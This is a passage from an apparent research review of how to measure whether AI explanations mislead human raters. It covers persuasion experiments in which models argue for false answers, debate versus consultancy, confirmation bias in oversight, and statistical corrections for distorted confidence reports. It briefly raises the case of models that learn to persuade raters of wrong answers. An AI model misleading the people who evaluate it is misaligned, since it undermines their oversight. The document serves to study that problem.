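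On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. When it argued for a false answer, students who had received four correct pieces of advice shifted toward that answer by 49 percentage points, and those who had received two correct and two incorrect pieces shifted by 25 points. These groups had only 24 and 21 students, respectively, so the sizes of the shifts are uncertain. Jones and colleagues use the coin-flip reading of the confidence scale, in which a confidence of 0 means complete indecision between the two answers. On that reading, a typical student began with a credence of about 0.40 in the false answer, and a 49-point shift would raise it to about 0.89.

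The students' answers provide a partial check on these reports. In the two groups, 96% and 71% switched to the false answer. Because there were only two options, a student who switched honestly must have come to think the false answer more likely, however they used the confidence scale. Their beliefs therefore changed, though their final credence may have been 0.6 instead of 0.89.

Jones and colleagues chose questions the students were unsure about, which probably made the students easier to persuade. They found no general advantage to arguing for the truth. Confidence rose by 37 points when the model's answer was false and 29 when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant.

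Feedback, which most raters don't get, reduced these errors over time. Across the experiments, students who were told the correct answers came to follow an always-correct model 67% of the time and an always-incorrect one 21% of the time. Without feedback, students followed the correct model 38% of the time and the incorrect one 48% of the time.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied DeepSeek R1, another model from early 2025. They showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and paid them for each correct verdict on the model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

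The data only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning make people accept more answers, correct or not, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75% but left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%. Sensitivity, calculated with the formula from signal detection theory, rose from 0.16 to 0.57, about the same as with two-sided explanations (0.54). With 25 participants in each group and about 100 verdicts behind each percentage, the study is too small to show which kind of explanation is better.

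Other recent results suggest that the effect on confidence depends on the question asked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. But participants were rating confidence in their own decisions, while Steyvers and colleagues asked about the model's answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a confident tone made people less likely to notice errors in a model's reasoning but hardly changed their stated trust, so asking only about trust would have missed the effect.

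### Judges who stay wrong

A rater can become surer of a false answer after talking to an AI system without changing their verdict. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded such changes in confidence in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, then either questioned a single GPT-4o consultant or watched two copies of GPT-4o debate, and then answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

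Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both times, confidence rose by 20.0 points after consultancy and 9.9 after debate.

Comparing 20.0 with 9.9 doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the judges who stayed wrong are not a random group. By the published counts, the consultant argued for the judge's mistake in about 39 of the 48 consultancy sessions where mainstream judges stayed wrong, whereas every debate included someone arguing against it. The 20-point rise therefore mostly reflects what happens when an AI system supports an error a person has already made.

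It is also unclear how many percentage points of credence this rise represents. Rahman and colleagues' "low" category covers ratings from 0 to 40, which, as with the ratings Carro and colleagues collected, may mean that the rater was nearly guessing. On the coin-flip reading, credence in the false answer would rise by 10 points instead of 20.

When Rahman and colleagues treated the final ratings as probabilities, the average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25, so the consultancy judges' reports were very poor guides to the truth. But squared error, like calibration error, combines the effects of mistaken beliefs and distorted reports.

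Interfaces for reviewing an AI's work, like arguments, can make people more confident in their errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface for reviewing the agent's steps made them more confident without meaningfully improving their verdicts. Their confidence rose most, by 0.85 standard deviations, when they accepted incorrect work.

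### Confirmation bias

People who check an answer independently may still keep a mistaken belief, because they may look mainly for evidence that supports what they already think. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this tendency in AI oversight. In the larger one, 106 freelancers each judged 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave probabilities before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions.

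Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of 39 participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

The bonus makes laziness a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that the reports were honest. An answer counted as correct if the participant gave the right option more than 50%, so a report of 95% earned the same bonus as a report of 55%. Participants who had decided on an answer could therefore exaggerate their confidence without reducing their bonus. A proper scoring rule would have addressed both laziness and exaggeration.

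A shift toward a wrong answer also doesn't by itself show bias. Someone who starts at 0.5 and learns only that a model is right 75% of the time should move to 0.75 on every answer, including the wrong ones, which is an increase of 1.10 in log odds. In Recchia and colleagues' other experiment, 192 people talked with GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and their log odds for the model's original answer rose by 0.80 on average when it was wrong and 1.51 when it was right. They moved less toward the wrong answers than a person who trusted only the 75% figure would have. The comparison is rough, because the model sometimes argued for the right answer in conversation after first giving the wrong one.

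The further rise after online research is better evidence of confirmation bias, since 20 minutes of searching should on average reveal some of the model's mistakes. But the wrong answers were plausible, and even an unbiased search might turn up pages that seem to support them. The best test would be to have other people research the same questions without seeing the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues had ten people do this. They were about as accurate as the main groups (73% compared with 73% and 74%), but their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the group is too small to show whether the model's answers biased the research.

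In the experiment with GPT-3.5, half of the participants first read an argument for each option. Their log odds for the model's answer rose by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the other half. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Recalibrating reports to observed accuracy

A simple way to remove calibration error from a dataset is to replace each score with the observed percentage of correct answers among those given that score. For example, if 55% of the answers that raters scored at 90% are correct, the researcher replaces each 90% with 55%.

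This is the right procedure for estimating whether answers are correct. A developer with 1,000 new answers that raters scored at 90% should expect about 550 to be correct, not 900. It doesn't matter whether the raters were deceived or just like high numbers, as long as the new answers and raters resemble the old ones. The developer would need to repeat the procedure after further training, because a model that has learned to persuade raters may get scores of 90% for answers that are correct even less often.

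Replacing a rater's reported credence with a corrected one is the wrong procedure for estimating what the rater believes. Suppose a rater has a credence of 0.5 in a wrong answer, reads the explanation, and then honestly reports a credence of 0.9, a shift of 0.4. If the researcher replaces 0.9 with 0.55, the measured shift falls to 0.05, even though the explanation thoroughly misled the rater.

The adjustment also removes the most from the systems that mislead raters most often. Suppose half of each system's answers are correct and raters start with a credence of 0.5, so their first reports need no adjustment. Each system's explanations then raise raters' credence in 100 of its answers to 0.9, and raters report this honestly.

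| | System X | System Y | System Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers among the 100 | 90 | 55 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that raters believe at 0.9 | 10 | 45 | 70 |
| Real shift on each wrong answer | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Shift after recalibration | +0.40 | +0.05 | −0.20 |

System Z misleads raters seven times as often as System X, but after recalibration it seems to move them toward the truth. If raters can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones at all, recalibration replaces every report, before and after the explanation, with the overall share of correct answers. The recalibrated reports would then show no shift, however strongly raters came to believe the wrong answers. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were nearly unable to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

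Recalibration produces an objective probability, the chance that an answer is correct given the rater's report. This is a useful benchmark for the rater's credence, but using it in place of the credence removes the rater's mistake, which is what the researcher set out to measure.

To correct distorted reports, a researcher needs questions on which the rater's credence is already known, such as those with induced probabilities in Danz and colleagues' experiment. Knowing the right answers isn't enough. If a rater is told that 70 of an urn's 100 balls are red but reports a 90% chance of drawing a red one, the extra 20 points probably come from distorted reporting rather than a mistaken belief. A rater who reports 70% for the urn and 90% for a wrong answer is more likely to have believed the answer.

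### Whether raters have precise credences

The distinction between mistaken beliefs and distorted reports assumes that a credence underlies the report. A rater working through a long proof may have no number in mind until the scale appears on the screen. If so, it makes little sense to say that the rater "believes 0.7 but writes 90%", and the distinction becomes less clear. Raters' habits of rounding to multiples of 10 and writing 50% for "no idea" give some support to this objection.

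One reply is to keep the idea of credence but represent a belief as a distribution instead of a single number, as *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) does. For a question with two possible states, the distribution can describe a person's uncertainty about their own belief. A rater might consider 0.7 the best figure but find anything from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable. The paper argues that distributions also help distinguish biases that look the same in single numbers. For example, a person who favors evidence for their existing view and one who ignores background information can report the same probability.

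A researcher who has only ranges for a rater's credences can often still tell which way the rater moved. If a rater's credence in a wrong answer goes from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between 0.7 and 0.9, the shift is between 10 and 50 points, certainly toward the wrong answer. If the later range is 0.5 to 0.7, the shift could be anywhere from −10 to +30 points, so its direction is uncertain.

Another reply appeals to choices, since a rater can prefer one bet to another without thinking of a number. Suppose someone writes 90% but would rather have an 80% chance of a prize than a bet that wins the same prize if the answer is correct. They may be undecided between that bet and any lottery with a chance between 60% and 80%, so their credence may have no exact value. Even so, 90% is too high to match their choices. We can therefore still distinguish the rater's belief from their report when the report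 falls outside this range, but not for small differences within it.

Reports are also not arbitrary. Steyvers and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings for each of the nine combinations of tone and length, and found that these averages correlated between pairs of participants at about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia. People without stable opinions would not react to the explanations so similarly. But averages hide the noise in single ratings, and some of the agreement could come from shared habits in using the scale.

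Large groups of raters help if each person picks a number roughly at random from the range they find reasonable, because the errors then tend to cancel. They don't help if nearly everyone picks from the top of their range. For single raters, the objection is strongest where a measure requires the most precision, as log odds do near 0% and 100%.

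## How distorted reports change the measured shift

Even when a rater's reports differ from their credences, the reports may show the direction in which the credences shifted, but they are much less likely to show the size of the shift. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on the rater's response function, which is the rule by which that rater turns a credence into a report.

A convenient model of this rule is a straight line in log odds. If p is the credence, r is the report, and "logit" stands for log odds, then

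logit(r) = a + b logit(p)

The intercept a moves all of a rater's reports up or down. With a = ln 2 and b = 1, the rater doubles the odds, so a credence of 0.5 becomes a report of 67%. The slope b stretches or compresses the reports. With a = 0, a slope of 0.5 turns a credence of 0.8 into a report of 67% and a credence of 0.99 into 91%, while a slope of 2 turns a credence of 0.8 into 94%. A rater with a = 0 and b = 1 reports every credence accurately.

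### Evidence for the log-odds form

Psychologists have found this pattern in many tasks where people judge or use probabilities. Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, describe earlier work in which two of them found that the straight line fitted 20 datasets from 12 studies well. The tasks included choosing between lotteries, estimating how often each letter appears in written English, and judging whether a faint signal was present. Most people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which corresponds to a slope below 1.

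Zhang and colleagues warn that the line is an empirical regularity that no theory explains. They propose a model in which people can represent only a limited range of log odds, so the line goes flat at both ends, and random noise affects each judgment. They tested it on 75 people who chose between lotteries and sure payments and estimated the share of black or white dots in a picture. For the average participant, the straight line fitted almost as well as the new model. For individuals, the new model was significantly closer at 8 of the 11 probabilities in the lottery task and 10 of the 11 in the dot task. About 10% of participants had the opposite distortion, underestimating small probabilities and overestimating large ones.

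A person's line also changes with the task. In the earlier work, the same participants had differently shaped distortions in different conditions, even when the researchers mixed the trials at random. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the brain stores a probability imprecisely and then combines it with an expectation about which probabilities are common. In this account, the distortion depends on the mix of probabilities a person has recently seen. If most were near 20% or 80%, estimates of other values tend to move toward those two.

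Another limitation is that these experiments compare people's judgments with objective probabilities, such as the actual share of black dots. The fitted line therefore combines errors in perceiving the probability with errors in reporting it, while a response function should contain only the reporting errors. The evidence makes the log-odds line a reasonable first guess about how raters report, but we can't infer a typical rater's slope from it.

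### One rater's shift

If a rater uses the same response function before and after reading an explanation, the intercept cancels from the change in log odds:

logit(r₂) − logit(r₁) = b [logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)]

The rater in the running example goes from a credence of 0.5 in a wrong answer to 0.8. If the slope is 0.5, the reports will look like this for two different intercepts:

| | Credence | Reports if a = 0 | Reports if a = ln 2 |
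| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| After | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Change in points | +30 | +17 | +13 |
| Change in log odds | +1.39 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Change in log₂ of "incorrect" | −1.32 bits | −0.58 bits | −0.74 bits |

The measured shift in log odds is half the real one for both intercepts. In the other two units, the measured shift depends on the intercept, and the two units rank the raters in opposite orders even though both raters' credences moved identically. A researcher who measured in points would conclude that the explanation had more effect on the rater with a = 0, while one who measured the loss of probability for the true state would conclude that it had less.

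The last column also shows that the measured shift can be wrong even when the final report is accurate. A rater with this response function reports a credence of 0.8 correctly, because the function crosses the line of honest reporting there. (In general, they cross where the log odds equal a/(1 − b).) The error in the shift comes entirely from the first report, which overstates the prior by 17 points.

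The slope multiplies all of a rater's log-odds shifts by the same number, so the ratios between reported shifts are correct, but only where the relationship between reported and actual log odds is linear. If one explanation raises the rater's log odds by 1.39 and another by 0.69, a slope of 0.5 will make the reported shifts 0.69 and 0.35, and the first will still be twice the second.

A strictly increasing response function preserves the direction of a single rater's shift, because a higher credence always produces a higher report. A rater whose report rises from 55% to 60% has therefore become more confident in the answer, provided that the response function stayed the same and the reports contain no random error.

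### Averages over raters

Even if every rater reports a shift in the correct direction, the average reported shift can have the wrong direction. Suppose two raters begin with a credence of 0.5 in a wrong answer. The explanation raises rater A's credence to 0.6, but A reports only a quarter of the change. It lowers rater B's credence to 0.45, and B reports all of it. Their average credence rises by 0.025, but the average reported credence falls by 0.0125.

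| | Credence before | Credence after | Report before | Report after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% | 52.5% |
| Rater B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.525 | 50% | 48.75% |

The explanation moved the average credence toward the false state, but the reports suggest that it moved raters toward the truth. Converting to log odds doesn't correct this, because A's slope (about 0.25) differs from B's (1). The average log odds of the credences rise by 0.10, while those of the reports fall by 0.05.

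To see when this can happen, let k be the fraction of a shift that a rater reports. Then

average reported shift = (average k) × (average shift) + covariance of k and shift

In the example, the first term is 0.625 × 2.5, or 1.56 points, and the covariance is −2.81, so their sum is −1.25 points. If the fraction that raters report is unrelated to how far they move, the covariance is zero and the average has the right sign. The sign can be wrong if the two are related. For example, raters who are uncomfortable with numbers might be easy to persuade and also reluctant to leave the middle of the scale, while experts resist the explanation and report precisely.

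A reversal also requires that raters move in different directions, because if every rater's credence rises, the average report must rise too. Reversal is therefore not a serious worry for large, one-sided effects, such as the one Jones and colleagues found when 96% of a group switched to the false answer. It matters more when the effects are small and mixed.

Even if all raters share one response function, their average report in percentage points can move in the opposite direction from their average credence. Suppose raters C and D both have a = 0 and b = 0.5. C's credence in a wrong answer rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so C's report rises from 75% to 91%. D's credence falls from 0.50 to 0.40, so D's report falls from 50% to 45%. The average credence falls by half a point, while the average report rises by about 5 points. When shifts are averaged in log odds, a shared linear response function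 can't cause such a reversal, because it multiplies every rater's shift by the same slope, but a shared nonlinear one still could.

Happiness researchers have argued about this problem for years. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that researchers can almost never tell from answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" which of two groups is happier on average, because some order-preserving change to the scale could reverse the ranking. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* replies with a simple test of whether relabeling the scale can reverse a particular result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) mentions some evidence that people's reports are close to a linear function of their actual wellbeing, which would make extreme relabelings implausible. Probability reports should be less vulnerable than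 happiness ratings because 80%, unlike "pretty happy", has an agreed meaning.

When raters share a response function, the researcher can check the direction of the shift by comparing the share of raters who report above each point on the scale before and after the explanation. If the later share is never lower, the average credence cannot have fallen under any shared increasing function. Raters C and D fail this check because the number reporting more than 48% fell from two to one, even though the number reporting more than 80% rose from none to one.

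A researcher can also count how many raters' reports rose and how many fell. If each rater's report is a strictly increasing function of their credence, with no random error, these counts are correct even if every rater's function is different. However, they don't measure the size of the shifts, and random error makes them much less accurate.

### Random error

People don't always give the same report for the same credence. If no rater's credence changes but each report contains some random error, about half of the raters whose reports change will seem to have moved toward the false state.

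In the urn experiment of Danz and colleagues, participants who knew only that honest reports were best misreported a stated chance 21.7% of the time, in no consistent direction. Across the main versions of the experiment, false reports were off by 16 to 18 points on average. If each of a rater's two reports has an independent 21.7% chance of such an error, about 39% of raters will make at least one. Because the errors have no consistent direction, about half of those raters, or nearly a fifth of all raters, would appear to have been misled by an explanation that had no effect on anyone. Raters who have to judge a long proof will probably be less consistent than people repeating a number from the screen.

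Errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a report cancel in an average of signed shifts, such as belief misalignment, but not in a measure that ignores direction, such as deceptive regret. With the error rate above, the average absolute change would be roughly 6 or 7 points when the real change is zero. A measure that counts rises and sets falls to zero would average about half that.

Random error can also bias the average signed shift in percentage points. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the noise is symmetric in log odds, so it is generally asymmetric in probabilities. Suppose a rater's credence rises from 50% to 80%, and each report is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low in log odds. The first report is then 73% or 27%, which average 50%, and the second is 92% or 60%, which average 76%. The average measured shift is therefore 26 points instead of 30.

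Selecting cases by their reports also introduces bias. Suppose a developer tests 100 explanations that have no effect, with five raters each. If the error in a single rater's change has a standard deviation of 10 points, the explanation that looks most misleading will show an average shift of about 11 points. The developer should test it again on new raters before drawing any conclusion.

Selecting questions by the first report alone can also distort the measured shift. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the final conversation was about a question on which the student had reported very little confidence. Some of those ratings must have been low partly by chance, so a second rating would tend to be higher even without a conversation. Because the model argued against the student's first answer, this drift would make the measured shift too small. In the third and fourth experiments,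 the final question was one the student had answered with high confidence. If some of those ratings were high partly by chance, they would tend to fall anyway, which would make an argument against the student's answer look more persuasive than it was.

### Rounding and ceilings

A rater who rounds no longer has a strictly increasing response function. Rounding to the nearest 10 points turns a rise from 0.46 to 0.54 into no change, and a rise from 0.54 to 0.56 into a rise of 10 points. Rounding can hide or exaggerate a shift, but it can't reverse the direction if the rater rounds the same way both times. These errors largely cancel over many raters with different credences.

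A ceiling on reports can only shrink measured rises in credence, so its errors don't cancel out. Suppose a rater reports every credence above 90% as 90%. A rise from 85% to 97% will appear as 5 points instead of 12, and a rise from 92% to 99% won't appear at all. The loss is greatest for answers that raters already found believable. If raters trust one AI system more than another before they read its explanations, a ceiling can therefore make the trusted system's explanations look less misleading than they are. No formula can recover a credence from a report at the ceiling, since many credences produce the same report.

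### When the response function changes

The intercept cancels only if it is the same in both reports. If it rises by 0.3 between them, a rater whose credence stays at 0.5 and whose first report is honest will report 50% and then 57%. A change in slope can be worse. If a rater's credence in a wrong answer stays at 0.8, but the slope is 1 for the first report and 0.5 for the second, the reports fall from 80% to 67%, as if the explanation had partly corrected the mistake.

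AI systems may cause such changes themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in pictures were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures with feedback, then practiced with the predictions of an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged 120 new pictures alone. Everyone practiced with the same predictions, but they were displayed differently. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted. A second saw recalibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

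For each participant, the researchers fitted a line predicting the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the report. A slope of 1 means the reports were as extreme as they should be, and a lower slope means they were too extreme. In the group with the cautious display, the average slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, but it barely changed in the other two groups. According to the fitted averages, pictures that the cautious group rated at 90% were blasts about 68% of the time at the start and about 77% at the end. This group's ability to tell blasts from other cells did not improve credibly more than the other groups' did, so most of the difference seems to come from participants giving less extreme numbers overall.

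That move could mean that participants had become less sure of their judgments, or that they had learned from the display to report the same credences more cautiously. We can't tell from the outcomes which explanation is right. If the second is even partly right, comparing a system that hedges with one that doesn't will mix the systems' effects on credence with their effects on how people use the scale.

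The same concern applies to Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate and consultancy, where confidence rose more after consultancy. Reading two opposing arguments might have made raters more reluctant to report high numbers, even if their credences were the same. The difference in how many raters abandoned a correct answer is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the confidence scale.

### Items with known probabilities

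The most direct remedy is to estimate each rater's response function from items on which the researcher knows the rater's credence, and then invert the function. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) did this for 21 students in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?* In the first part of the experiment, the students saw 20 tosses of a coin and reported the probability that it was "false", meaning that it tended to repeat its previous result. They were paid by the quadratic rule.

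In the second part, each student made nine choices from lists of 21 gambles. Each gamble paid what a particular report would have earned, but the students now knew the chances, which ran from 10% to 90%. For example, a student who picked the gamble matching a report of 70% when the chance was 80% would presumably report 70% when holding a credence of 80%. Sonnemans and Offerman plotted each student's nine choices, joined them with straight lines, and used the resulting curve to convert the student's earlier reports into credences. For one student, a report of 70% became a credence of 65%. The same student's curve was flat between 90% and 100%, so a report of 100% became 95%, the middle of that range.

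The corrections changed 79% of the reports by 5 points or less and moved the average only from 60.8% to 60.3%. A person who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would have averaged 45.9%. By this method, almost all of the 15-point gap came from mistaken beliefs about the coin rather than from distorted reports. The sample was small, and the researchers excluded three students whose curves went down in places, because such curves can't be reversed.

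The gambles could reveal only distortions caused by the payment, such as those from risk aversion. They couldn't reveal that a student wrote 50% to mean "no idea", because the students didn't write any probabilities in that part. For unpaid ratings, a researcher would have to ask for reports of known chances. But if the item states that 70 of 100 balls are red, most raters will copy the number, and their response functions will look perfect. The same raters may still exaggerate when they put a number on a vague feeling that a proof is sound.

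The researcher can make copying impossible by showing a picture of many red and blue balls for a second or two. The rater then has to form an impression before reporting it, as when judging an answer. But raters may misjudge the picture, and the correction will treat that error as a reporting habit. Findings by Zhang and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues also suggest that a curve from one task may not fit another. At a minimum, the known items should cover the same range of probabilities as the reports the researcher wants to correct.

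### The correction applied to the example

Suppose the rater in the running example first judges three such pictures. For now, assume the rater perceives the share of red balls correctly.

| Share of red balls | Log odds | Rater's report | Log odds of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −1.39 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |

The log odds of the reports rise by 1.39 while those of the actual shares rise by 2.77, so the slope b is 0.5. At a share of 50%, the report has log odds of 0.69, so the intercept a is ln 2. To recover a credence from a report, the researcher turns the formula around:

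logit(p) = [logit(r) − a] / b

With these values, this means dividing the odds of the report by 2 and squaring the result.

The rater then reports a credence of 67% in the wrong answer before reading the explanation and 80% afterwards. Correcting for the distortion changes the first report's odds from 2 to (2/2)² = 1, a credence of 50%, and the second's from 4 to (4/2)² = 4, a credence of 80%. The measured shift is 13 points, but the rater's credence actually rose by 30. In log odds, the measured shift is 0.69 and the actual shift is 1.39.

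Real data would be messier, because dividing by a slope below 1 magnifies every error. Most people would round the first report from 67% to 70%, which would make the corrected prior 58% and the shift 22 points. An error in the slope matters about as much. If the researcher keeps the same intercept but estimates the slope at 0.4, the corrected posterior is 85%, and at 0.7 it is 73%. Three pictures could easily leave this much uncertainty, so the researcher should show more of them and report a range for the corrected shift.

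More pictures would also test whether the line is right. With these values, the rater should report about 86% for a picture with 90% red balls. If the rater reports 80% again, the rater's reports have reached a ceiling. A report of 80% for the AI's answer could then mean any credence of 0.8 or more, and the researcher can conclude only that the shift was at least 30 points.

### Anchoring vignettes

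Survey researchers often can't use known probabilities, because they study things like health or life satisfaction. Instead, they ask everyone to rate the same anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person, and use differences in these ratings to adjust people's ratings of themselves. According to *Slipping anchor?*, this method assumes vignette equivalence (everyone understands the description as the same state) and response consistency (people use the scale in the same way for the vignette as for their own situation).

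In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) try to make the first assumption safer by using calibration questions that have the same objective answer for everyone. Among about 3,350 workers on Mechanical Turk, they found substantial differences in scale use that were correlated with demographic characteristics. If the same is true of raters' probability reports, comparisons between groups of raters are especially risky. The method can detect both shifts and stretches of the scale, which correspond to a and b. In comments on the paper, Kaiser (2026) points out that the method assumes that one person's use of the scale is a shifted and stretched version of another's, and that people perceive the calibration items alike.

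A vignette for raters of AI answers might read, "A careful student has checked this solution twice and found no mistake, but she isn't sure that one of the theorems applies. How likely is the solution to be correct?" Suppose rater E gives two such vignettes 50% and 80%, while rater F gives them 50% and 67%. If both raters have the same credences about the vignettes, F's slope is half of E's, and a researcher can convert F's reports to E's scale. But E's scale may also be inaccurate. If everyone exaggerates in the same way, the researcher can't detect it from the vignettes, because she doesn't know what credence each description ought to produce.

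Vignette equivalence is also doubtful, since one rater may trust careful students more than another rater does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions and concluded that the vignettes it examined did not make people's health ratings comparable. For probabilities, pictures with a known share of red balls seem preferable, because the researcher at least knows the right answer.

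### Comparisons within raters and control items

Researchers can avoid some distortions without estimating anyone's response function. If every rater judges explanations from both AI systems, stable differences between raters can't create a difference between the systems. A rater with a slope of 0.5 will report half of each system's effect in log odds but still rank the two systems correctly. The average difference across raters can still have the wrong sign, because raters with steep slopes have more influence on it.

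The drawback is that one judgment can affect the next. For this reason, Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so their data contain too few reports per person to estimate anyone's response function. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, seeing a system's cautious probabilities may have led people to report less extreme ones themselves. If that happens, raters who see the cautious system first will also report differently on the second. Randomizing the order lets a researcher detect this effect and balance it between the systems, but doesn't remove it.

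Randomly assigning raters to answers ensures, with enough raters, that each answer gets about the same mix of cautious and extreme reporters, so a difference between answers isn't due to who happened to judge them. It doesn't prevent the reversal involving raters A and B. A thousand raters like A and a thousand like B, all randomly assigned, would produce the same misleading average, and it would appear more precise. Random assignment also doesn't help if the answers themselves change how people report.

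Control items can measure how reports change when no AI system is trying to persuade the rater. The rater sees a question with a possible answer, reports a credence, reads a neutral passage of about the same length as an AI explanation, and reports again. Any average change on these items reflects drift in how raters use the scale or the effect of thinking again, and the researcher can subtract it from the change on items with an AI explanation. This assumes the drift would have been the same with an explanation.

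If the errors are independent of the real shifts, their effect can be removed by subtracting mean squared changes, but not mean absolute changes. Suppose the root-mean-square change is 7 points on control items and 15 points on items with an explanation. If the changes on control items are only random error, the real shifts have a root-mean-square size of √(15² − 7²), or about 13 points. An explanation that confuses raters would make their second reports noisier than on control items, so this estimate would be too high.

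### Hierarchical models

Estimating a separate line for each rater takes many items per rater, because estimates from a few items vary widely by chance. Hierarchical models reduce this problem by assuming that the raters' intercepts and slopes come from a common distribution. They estimate that distribution from all the raters' data and pull each rater's values toward the average, most strongly for raters with little data.

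Suppose the three pictures give the rater in the running example a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, while slopes in the whole group average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two pieces of information are equally precise, so the model weights them equally and estimates a slope of 0.65. With the intercept unchanged, the corrected posterior is 74% instead of 80%. If this rater's true slope is 0.5, the adjustment makes the estimate worse, but over a large group such adjustments make the estimates more accurate on average.

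*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used a model of this kind to relate the log odds of the probabilities that workers estimated from charts to the log odds of the true probabilities. The model gave each worker their own intercept and slope, let the slope change with practice, and let the size of the random error differ between workers. A similar model could give raters a different slope for each AI system, so that researchers could test whether the systems change how raters report. Raters would need to judge known items both before and after using each system.

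These models depend on those known items. The before-and-after reports on AI answers alone determine only the product of slope and shift. A reported change of 0.69 could come from a slope of 1 and a real shift of 0.69, or from a slope of 0.5 and a real shift of 1.39. A model that assumes a distribution of slopes will still produce an estimate of the real shift, but it will rely on that assumption to separate the shift from the slope.

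Researchers often know whether the answers are correct, but using correctness to fill the gap gives a slope that combines raters' mistaken beliefs with their reporting habits, as any recalibration to accuracy does. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), for example, uses the same log-odds line to adjust forecasters' probabilities so that they match how often the events happen. Putting such a slope into a hierarchical model would estimate it more precisely but would not separate mistaken beliefs from reporting habits.
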